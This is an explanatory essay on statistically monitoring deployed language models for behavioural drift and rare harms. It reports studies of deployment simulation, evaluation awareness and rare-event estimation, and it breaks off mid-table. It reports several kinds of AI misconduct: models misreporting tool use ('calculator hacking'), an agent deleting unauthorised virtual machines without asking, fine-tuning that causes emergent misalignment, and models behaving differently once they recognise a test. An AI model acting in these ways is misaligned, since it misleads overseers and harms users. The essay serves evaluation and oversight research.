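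These readings also respond to harmless training. Training Qwen on correct medical advice alone moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as then adding harmful answers did, but did not make its behaviour more self-interested. An operator who compared the fine-tuned model only with the original would have raised a false alarm. Nghiem and colleagues found that two training runs had moved a Llama model equally far along the main direction of drift, although one resulting model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Using all seven traits together helped to distinguish such cases.

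The usual error bars on internal readings can be far too narrow. Redrawing the test prompts changed Kaplan's readings by 1% to 3% of the full shift, but repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed, which sets the random choices made during training, changed some of them by about 20%. For power-seeking the difference was 16%, so the 71% figure is only approximate.

Behaviour can also vary between training runs. Kaplan's repeated runs agreed within their intervals, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found less consistency after fine-tuning open models on insecure code with two seeds each. In three of the models, the misalignment was statistically significant with only one of the two seeds. Asking more questions cannot reduce this variation, so a developer who wants to know what a type of training does has to repeat the training. A pharmacy chain doesn't need to do this if it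 wants to know only whether its current assistant is safe.

### What to fix, vary and report

Kaplan's resolution figures apply to two small open models and three dispositions, and the sudden drop at the 90% share with reasoning on comes from single training runs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on incorrect advice about health and other subjects also made GPT-4o, a larger model, broadly misaligned. But nobody has shown that reasoning hides drift as completely in large models, and Kaplan did not test ordinary provider updates, which may cause smaller changes than deliberate training on bad advice. The questions also looked like tests, with an average rating of 6 out of 7 for test-likeness, which could affect the results for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

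A monitor should use the same judge, judge prompt, questions, server, sampling settings and reasoning limit for both versions, and treat unfinished replies the same way. It should also rerun the old version alongside the new one. If the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its assistant on old chat logs of doubtful quality, it should train a second version on the same number of reliable logs. Otherwise it cannot separate the effect of the bad advice from that of fine-tuning itself. Questions that the original model nearly always answers in the aligned way leave little room to detect improvement and can make a decline look smaller than it is, so the chain should include some harder ones.

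The tests should run both with and without reasoning, even if the product normally uses only one setting, because an operator may later shorten the reasoning to save money. The wording and format of the prompts should also vary. Some prompts should resemble the fine-tuning data, since Dubiński and colleagues' model looked safe until it was given prompts like that.

For each disposition and setting, the report should give the drift with an interval computed by resampling whole questions, the result of the null test, the minimum detectable change and the share of questions left unanswered. If the tests detect no drift, the report should also give the equivalence bound. The operator should keep every reply so that a better judge, if one becomes available, can label the old and new versions' replies by the same standard.

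## Can old conversations show how a new model will behave?

Kaplan's questions looked like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual. Real conversations avoid much of this problem and cover situations that no test author would think of, but a new model has none before its release. Williams and colleagues therefore have it answer conversations that users held with its predecessor. They first described this method, deployment simulation, in December 2025 and reported a large test of it in June 2026. It has five steps:

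1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of tracked categories.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for every category, then label the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that category.
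5. After release, label a sample of the new model's real conversations with the same judge and instructions, and compare the rates with the forecasts.

This is regeneration of responses, not resampling of records.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy assistant for a painkiller, the old assistant recommends ibuprofen, and the customer then mentions taking blood thinners. If the program picks the message about blood thinners, the new assistant receives the conversation so far, including the old assistant's bad advice, and writes one reply. The simulation ends there, so it doesn't show how the customer would have responded. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

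### Forecasts for four releases

The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers left out some conversations, including temporary chats, those from business accounts and those with attached files, so the results may not hold for them. GPT-5 judged the replies in 20 categories. Eleven are forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

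OpenAI already had a test for nine of these categories, a set of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods applied, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times, and the existing test did so 7 times.

That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so those prompts could not predict any change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. In their forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the result to their GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from that model. The simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two. The other nine cases come from GPT-5.1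 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers analysed retrospectively.

The simulation also forecasts a rate for each category. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or about 7. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates. A forecast can do well on both measures without predicting any changes, because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others and many rates barely change between models. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

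Williams and colleagues had chosen this "no change" forecast as their main point of comparison. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts, then compared the average scores with a sign-flip test across categories. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed ("no change") | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed |
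|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast of "no change" could not have done. But it also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, when they actually rose, and this error hurt its score slightly more than the correct forecast about tools had helped. It also missed a large rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance.

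The simulation's forecast was closer to the observed rate than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Before release, however, a developer has only the forecasts and doesn't know which rates will change. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those eight rates then moved in the forecast direction, and three moved in the opposite direction.

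### Corrections after the outcomes were known

The researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

During the analysis, the team found two mistakes. A programming error had affected the rates that they derived from the difficult prompts, and correcting it made those forecasts better. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look much worse than it was. The p-values at each stage, for the claim that the simulation is the better forecast:

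| Stage | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The 0.047 is just under the usual limit of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that it should not count as confirmatory. A confirmatory test has to follow a plan fixed before the researchers saw the outcomes. Otherwise they may unintentionally look harder for errors when a result disappoints them. Both corrections here hurt the simulation, so there is little reason to suspect bias. The comparison is still weak, because the only forecasts from before the release gave 0.13 and the test covers just nine categories. The researchers also had to fit a line for each category to only three earlier models to turn the difficult prompts' scores into rates, which put the prompts at a disadvantage.

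### The largest miss

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Its rate roughly tripled from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. The simulation had forecast a fall to 1.7, so the observed rate was about 21 times the forecast.

An error like this can arise because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations changed after the old ones took place. To separate the two, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own users. They could then split the error into two factors:

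- **Environment error** compares GPT-5.4's observed rate with its simulated rate on its own users' conversations. The model and the kind of conversation are the same, so only the environment differs.
- **Conversation error** compares GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own users' conversations with its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's. The model and the environment are the same, so only the conversations differ.

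These errors multiply to give the total error, though they can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since dealt with this difference. A behaviour that depends on a browser tool would be especially sensitive to it.

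This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. The researchers also drew the conversations from a wide period, and now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that step 3, the search for new misbehaviour, works. Williams and colleagues report that the search would have found this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release, but that is a single success, in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, they found no new kind of misbehaviour above their detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000.

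### How OpenAI has used the forecasts since

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model in April, called the method experimental and warned that its estimates "sometimes" had "significant biases". By July the company trusted it more. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol answer GPT-5.5's old conversations, and compared the two simulations with each other rather than with real traffic. This cancels any error in the environment that affects both models equally. In an earlier pair of models, the simulated harassment rates were close, at 36.5 for GPT-5.4 and 37.6 for GPT-5.2. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's observed rate of 56.0 would suggest a much larger improvement.

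OpenAI can also estimate the environment error before release by having the old model answer its own old conversations. For GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for forbidden content, but several of those for dishonesty and similar behaviour were too large to be due to chance. This check cannot detect an error that affects only the new model.

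OpenAI predicted from the comparison that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%), about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task. It tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one of these predictions could easily be due to chance.

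OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the observed rates because it had changed its simulation too much in the meantime, so it is unknown whether the forecasts came true. OpenAI promised to do better in future. A developer that wants to preserve this check has to keep the old procedure running until the results are in, or at least apply the new procedure to the earlier model as well.

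### Agents and simulated tools

An agent does more than write replies. It runs commands, edits files and sends requests over the network, and what it does next depends on what comes back. Letting an unreleased agent repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the very damage that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues have another language model stand in for the tools and write what each command would probably have returned. This simulator can consult:

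- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands that need nothing from outside
- a database of earlier commands and their results
- network services that it can read but not change.

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated continuation of a session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four sources of information, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

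Simulated and real sessions may differ even if a judge cannot tell them apart. There is better evidence that they are similar: GPT-5.4 misbehaved at close to its original rates when it repeated its own sessions with simulated tools. But a model repeating its own work tends to issue the same commands, and the simulator has the real results for those. The original session helps the simulator less when a new model takes a different path, which is when a forecast would be most useful. In the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, it chose the simulated session over the real one only 42% of the time. This may be because a stronger judge notices more, or because the new model strayed further from the original sessions.

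One check against real use supports the agent forecasts. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that monitoring of its staff's real sessions showed increases of similar size, though such actions remained rare. In one of those sessions, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others and deleted work on them without asking. The forecast was not fully independent of the outcome, because some of the old sessions used in the simulation came from a late test version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

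The forecast for the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was more favourable. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

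A deployer can also use simulated tools to decide which versions of an agent to try with real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for its customer-service agents. The agent chooses its own tools, but tools that would read or change customer records return invented replies in the correct format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that interprets tool calls. Nubank does not treat the results as forecasts of real rates. This may be the more realistic option for the pharmacy chain, since it would catch an assistant that cannot open the medicines database and does not require a faithful copy of everything around the assistant.

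### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers do not have access to ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The people in it got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three of the GPT-5 models write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting behaviour rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

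*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The estimates can therefore separate common failures from very rare ones, but an estimate of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate of 1 or 100. This accuracy is better than one might expect from conversations that were two to three years old, but well short of what an auditor would need to certify a model. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in real use, though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those conversations.

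Outside researchers usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either, and some categories of behaviour are hard to judge without it. For example, a judge can hardly tell whether a model concealed its uncertainty without knowing whether it was uncertain. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for dishonesty and related behaviour, but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

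WildChat works worst for behaviour connected with tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors in six such categories about 37 times as large as those in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6, which covers eight categories including these six, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. It is still plausible that errors are larger in these categories, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

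Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which cannot share their logs with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and these scores ranked the models almost identically to the WildChat results (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect everyday faults such as poor refusals and made-up facts. The data fit both explanations, and the second would make the agreement much less reassuring. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Using another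 OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but that check would not detect a bias shared by both judges.

### Can a model tell that the conversation is a replay?

If a new model could recognise a simulation, the forecasts would have the same weakness as traditional tests. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also searched the reasoning behind the replies for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone would check or grade the reply. The results, in per cent of transcripts:

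| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4 | 5.1 | 98.9 to 100 |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1.2 to 26.8 (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about checks or grading | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.8 to 76.0 |

The traditional tests ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. The copy of GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of them as tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also often mistook real conversations for tests when people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

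Simulated traffic looked slightly less like a test than real traffic on all three measures. A commenter on the study's forum post suggested that this is because models sometimes suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less in a simulation without realistic tools. If that is right, the lower figures are a sign that the simulated environment is imperfect.

A more important gap in this check is that GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had written itself. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which a different model wrote all the earlier replies, and those replies may be unlike its own.

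In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether coding sessions written by the same six models came from a test. All the sessions were from real use, so they should all have scored low, but which model wrote a session explained 11.3% of the variance in the scores. Every judge rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

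Li and colleagues then applied OpenAI's procedure. Each judge replaced the last one, three, five or nine messages of a session with its own and scored the result. The original writer explained 11.3% of the variance after one replacement, 10.2% after three, 8.4% after five and 9.9% after nine. Replacing the final reply therefore did nothing to remove the traces of the original model, and replacing nine messages did little. The traces seem to lie mainly in the writing. When they kept only the user's first message and one reply, the writer explained 2.8% of the variance, and 1.0% when the judge wrote the reply.

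The finding does not refute OpenAI's forecasts. Li and colleagues measured whether transcripts looked like tests, not whether models behaved differently as a result. They used only about 30 sessions per writer for each judge at each depth, and the models had no working tools when they wrote the new messages, which could itself have looked suspicious. They advise using conversations written by a model from the same family, as OpenAI did in its forecasts from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The finding is a stronger objection to the comparison of companies on WildChat, where OpenAI's models continued from their predecessors' replies and other companies' models continued from replies by unrelated models. The problem is limited because many WildChat conversations are short, with few or no earlier replies.

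The pharmacy chain would face the same difficulty if it switched to another supplier's assistant. It could restrict the simulation to customers' first messages, which contain nothing the old assistant wrote. The forecast would then leave out the later parts of long conversations, where Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in when they referred users to help.

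## How rare a harm can monitoring rule out?

A simulated deployment, like an audit of real traffic, can only count harms that occur in the sample. Suppose the pharmacists read 10,000 random conversations looking for recommended doses that could kill, and find none. As with a perfect accuracy score, every resample gives the same result, so the plain bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero.

To get a useful upper bound, the analyst can ask how high the true rate could be before a sample without any harm became unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations contain no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the exact 95% upper bound:

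p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 conversations, the bound is 0.03%. (The Wilson interval extends slightly further, to 0.038%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

A rate of 0.03% would mean 72 potentially fatal recommendations in the pharmacy's 240,000 monthly conversations. For a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, it would mean about 3,000 harms a day. To show that such a chatbot causes less than one harm a day on average, its operator would need to check about 30 million conversations, or three days' traffic, and find no harms.

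Even then, the bound holds only if the labels are correct. If a judge detects only 80% of harmful conversations, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Clustering also raises the bound. If the 10,000 conversations came from 1,000 customers, and a fault affected either all of a customer's conversations or none, the effective sample size would be 1,000 and the bound would be 0.3%.

### A single event and the worst event

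Now suppose one of the 10,000 conversations is harmful. A resample of n = 10,000 conversations misses it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 1/e, or 37%. The percentile interval therefore runs from zero to 0.03%, even though the harm has happened once and its rate cannot be zero. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.0003% to 0.056%, so the bootstrap's upper limit is about half what it should be. Anglin's pseudo-counts might help, but Anglin did not test them on events this rare.

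The bootstrap also fails for the largest value in a sample. Suppose the pharmacists score the severity of every error from 0 to 100, and the worst error in 10,000 conversations scores 71. No resample can contain a higher score, so the interval for the worst error never extends above 71. But if ties are rare, a fresh sample of 10,000 has a 50% chance of containing something worse, and the month's other 230,000 conversations have a 96% chance. A larger sample does not fix the interval, because about 63% of resamples still contain the observed maximum.

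### The threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour

An operator looking for unknown kinds of harm needs a stricter calculation than 3/n. When Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, their detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000 rested on four numbers:

- They had about 700,000 replies.
- They assumed that their search would find any new type that occurred at least ten times.
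- They allowed for up to ten unknown types.
- They accepted a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold.

Sharing the 5% among ten types leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the lowest rate at which a type has at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times in the sample. That requires an expected count of 20, and 20/700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000. The same calculation with other assumptions gives:

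| Occurrences needed for detection | Unknown types allowed for | Expected count at the threshold | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |

The top row is the 3/n rule. Needing ten occurrences raises the threshold far more than allowing for ten types does.

The least certain assumption is that the auditors will notice anything that occurs ten times. Ten odd replies among 700,000 are easy to overlook, especially if each looks like an ordinary mistake. If the auditors needed 50 occurrences to recognise a pattern, the threshold would be 10 per 100,000.

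Even if the assumption holds, a misbehaviour just below the threshold could occur about 290 times in every 10 million replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is just under 10%. They add half an event to every count to avoid forecasts of exactly zero, but the result is not an upper bound. With no events in 10,000 records, the forecast is 0.005%, a sixth of the 3/n bound. For rarer failures, they suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the imbalance.

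### Sampling where harm is likelier

Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of every million conversations as suspicious. The pharmacists read all 1,000 and find 300 harmful ones. They also read a random 1,000 of the other 999,000 and find one. Every conversation in that random sample stands for 999 unflagged ones, so the estimated number of harmful conversations per million is

300 × 1 + 1 × 999 = 1,299

The 300 is an exact count, but 77% of the estimate comes from the single harmful record in the unflagged sample. The estimate would have been 300 if the random sample had missed that record, and about 2,300 if it had included one more like it. An exact 95% interval for the unflagged part puts the total between about 325 and 5,850. If the chain bootstraps the unflagged sample instead, the harmful record is missing from 37% of the resamples, and the interval runs from 300 to about 3,300.

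In this example, the pharmacists would have got a more precise estimate by reading 2,000 random conversations. The standard error would have been about 800, compared with 1,000 for the targeted audit, because the filter catches less than a quarter of the harm and the pharmacists spend half their reading on conversations it flagged. If the filter caught 90% of the harm, leaving only 33 harmful conversations per million unflagged, the standard error would be about 180 for the targeted audit and about 410 for the random one.

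With such a good filter, the pharmacists would usually find no harm in their 1,000 unflagged conversations. By the 3/n rule, there could still be up to about 3,000 harmful conversations among the 999,000 unflagged ones. To lower that limit to 300, they would have to read about 10,000 unflagged conversations without finding any harm. Even with a good filter, ruling out the harm it misses takes a large random sample.

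### Making rare answers common

An operator with access to a model's internals can apply the same weighting to answers that the model has not yet written. This method is called importance sampling. The operator generates answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated harm rate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × p(answer)/q(answer)]

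Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to the same text. Suppose the altered model writes a certain harmful answer 2% of the time and the original writes it 0.001% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the altered model will write the answer about 20 times, each with a weight p/q of 0.0005. Adding these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.001%, the original model's rate. Sampling from the original would take about 100,000 attempts to produce the answer once. The method generates new text, so it does not resample records.

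Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. They first showed that it is needed because checking one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next word, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

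To build the altered model, they compared the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference to its activations as it wrote. They kept the altered model close to the original by blending the two or by switching back to the original after the first few words. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. However, the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no harm, so it could not test the method on the rarest cases.

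An estimate for one request may not apply to the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate of harmful answers from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% for the worst paraphrase. The worst of 25 paraphrases overstates the typical effect, but a user who rephrases a refused request is looking for wording that gets an answer in much the same way.

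Importance sampling breaks down when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, after it was trained to write more secure code. The researchers reversed the training's effect on the probability of every next word, then pushed further in the same direction until insecure code became common. The strength of the push, α, is −1 for the trained model, 0 for the model before training, and positive for any push past that point. In one example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5.

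They then estimated the original failure rate in two ways. One was importance sampling. The other assumed that the logarithm of the failure rate, P, changes along a straight line as α changes:

log P(−1) ≈ log P(4.5) − 5.5 × slope

They calculated the slope from the failing answers by averaging how fast each answer's log-probability changes with α. Of 41 straight-line estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting.

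On longer pieces of code, the importance sampling estimates were sometimes wrong by a factor of almost 100. In one task with a true failure rate of about 1.2 in 10,000, the estimate was only 1.3% of the true rate, because the altered model had produced none of the programs behind the original model's known failures. The bootstrap interval was narrow and far too low, running from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate. As with the zero-event sample, redrawing the records could not reveal a kind of failure missing from them. In another task, one rare failure with a huge weight made the estimate 11 times too high. The straight line avoided the worst of these errors, but its estimate was too high by a factor of five in one task and too low by a factor of eight in another.

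Analysts often look for a low effective sample size as a warning sign, since it falls when a few answers have most of the weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that it can stay high even when the altered model never produces an important kind of failure, because missing answers have no weights.

Most tests of these methods find the true rates by direct counting, which is uncertain when events are rare. Yang and colleagues also address this problem, mostly by using events whose probability they could calculate precisely, such as the appearance of a particular word fragment in a short text, with rates as low as 1 in a billion. They trained the altered model to make the event common while limiting how far it moved from the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 128 answers typically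 gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated attempts. That is impressive for so few answers, but nobody has shown that the method works as well for harmful advice, which can take far more forms than a single word fragment.

### Extrapolating to rare questions

Harm can also be rare because few questions trigger it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often random inputs make very small models choose a particular next word. They selected words with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling nearly always gave an estimate of zero.

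The first approach, importance sampling, sampled input words more often if they pushed the model towards the target word. The second, activation extrapolation, did not need to find any input that produced the target word. It split the model's final internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. With n inputs, this gave n² artificial states, and the estimated probability of the target word was the share of these states that would produce it.

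Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Activation extrapolation is wrong if the two parts depend on each other, which can happen even when they are uncorrelated. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which may be impossible for some models. Their scores somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy because they adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other words. The inputs were also strings of independently chosen words, which are far simpler than real questions.

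In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be varied. They calculated that plain sampling would need 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. But failures were concentrated in a few inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Kim and colleagues repeatedly tested batches of problems and made the values that led to failures more common in the next batch. In the best case, this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156.

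To avoid enormous weights, they mixed in some problems from the original distribution. If these make up a share s of all the problems, no weight can exceed 1/s. They also excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure, so their results do not show how the method performs when the first batches contain no failures.

Outside testers without access to a model's internals can instead estimate the probability of a rare event in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, search for similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each of three steps keeps the worst tenth, and 20% of the final group exceeds the limit for severe behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues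 used this method to measure excessively long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 queries. The estimate depends heavily on how the tester generates the random prompts, and they warn against reading it as a rate in real use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from ordinary test questions to a much larger number of questions. For each question, they estimate p, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, and convert it into a score:

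score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of questions above a given high score often falls in a straight line as that score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

Suppose 1 question in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Between these two, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line is extended, −ln p falls by another quarter for each further factor of ten, so 1 question in 10,000 would have at least a 0.6% chance and 1 in 100,000 at least a 2% chance. Unlike a bootstrapped maximum, this forecast can exceed anything in the sample, but it depends on the line staying straight.

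In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous direction. These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When the researchers instead sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word, the average error was only about a factor of 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were much higher.

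The line can be wrong because ten scores are a small sample, and because the highest scores in a small test may not yet follow the pattern of the true extremes. A rare trigger can also be missing from the test. If the pharmacy assistant gave dangerous advice only about one medicine, which one customer in 50,000 mentions, a test of 1,000 random questions would have a 98% chance of missing it, and nothing in the other scores would reveal the fault. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of questions used to make them, and always with questions of the same kind. They did not test what happens when users adapt, as people who want forbidden information usually do. They suggest also applying the method to live traffic, so that an operator can update the forecast when users begin to ask different questions.

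## What can monitoring show about a system that is hard to control?

Every harm rate, including a forecast of rare harm, rests on records that somebody kept and labels that somebody trusts. Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know what share of all its conversations will be harmful next month. It has only the share of this month's sample that a judge labelled harmful. The gap between the two figures is the sum of four errors:

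estimate − future rate = sampling error + labelling error + selection error + later change

With invented figures, the sum might look like this:

| Harm rate | Value | Error at this step, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful in a sample of 1,000 recorded conversations | 1.2% | |
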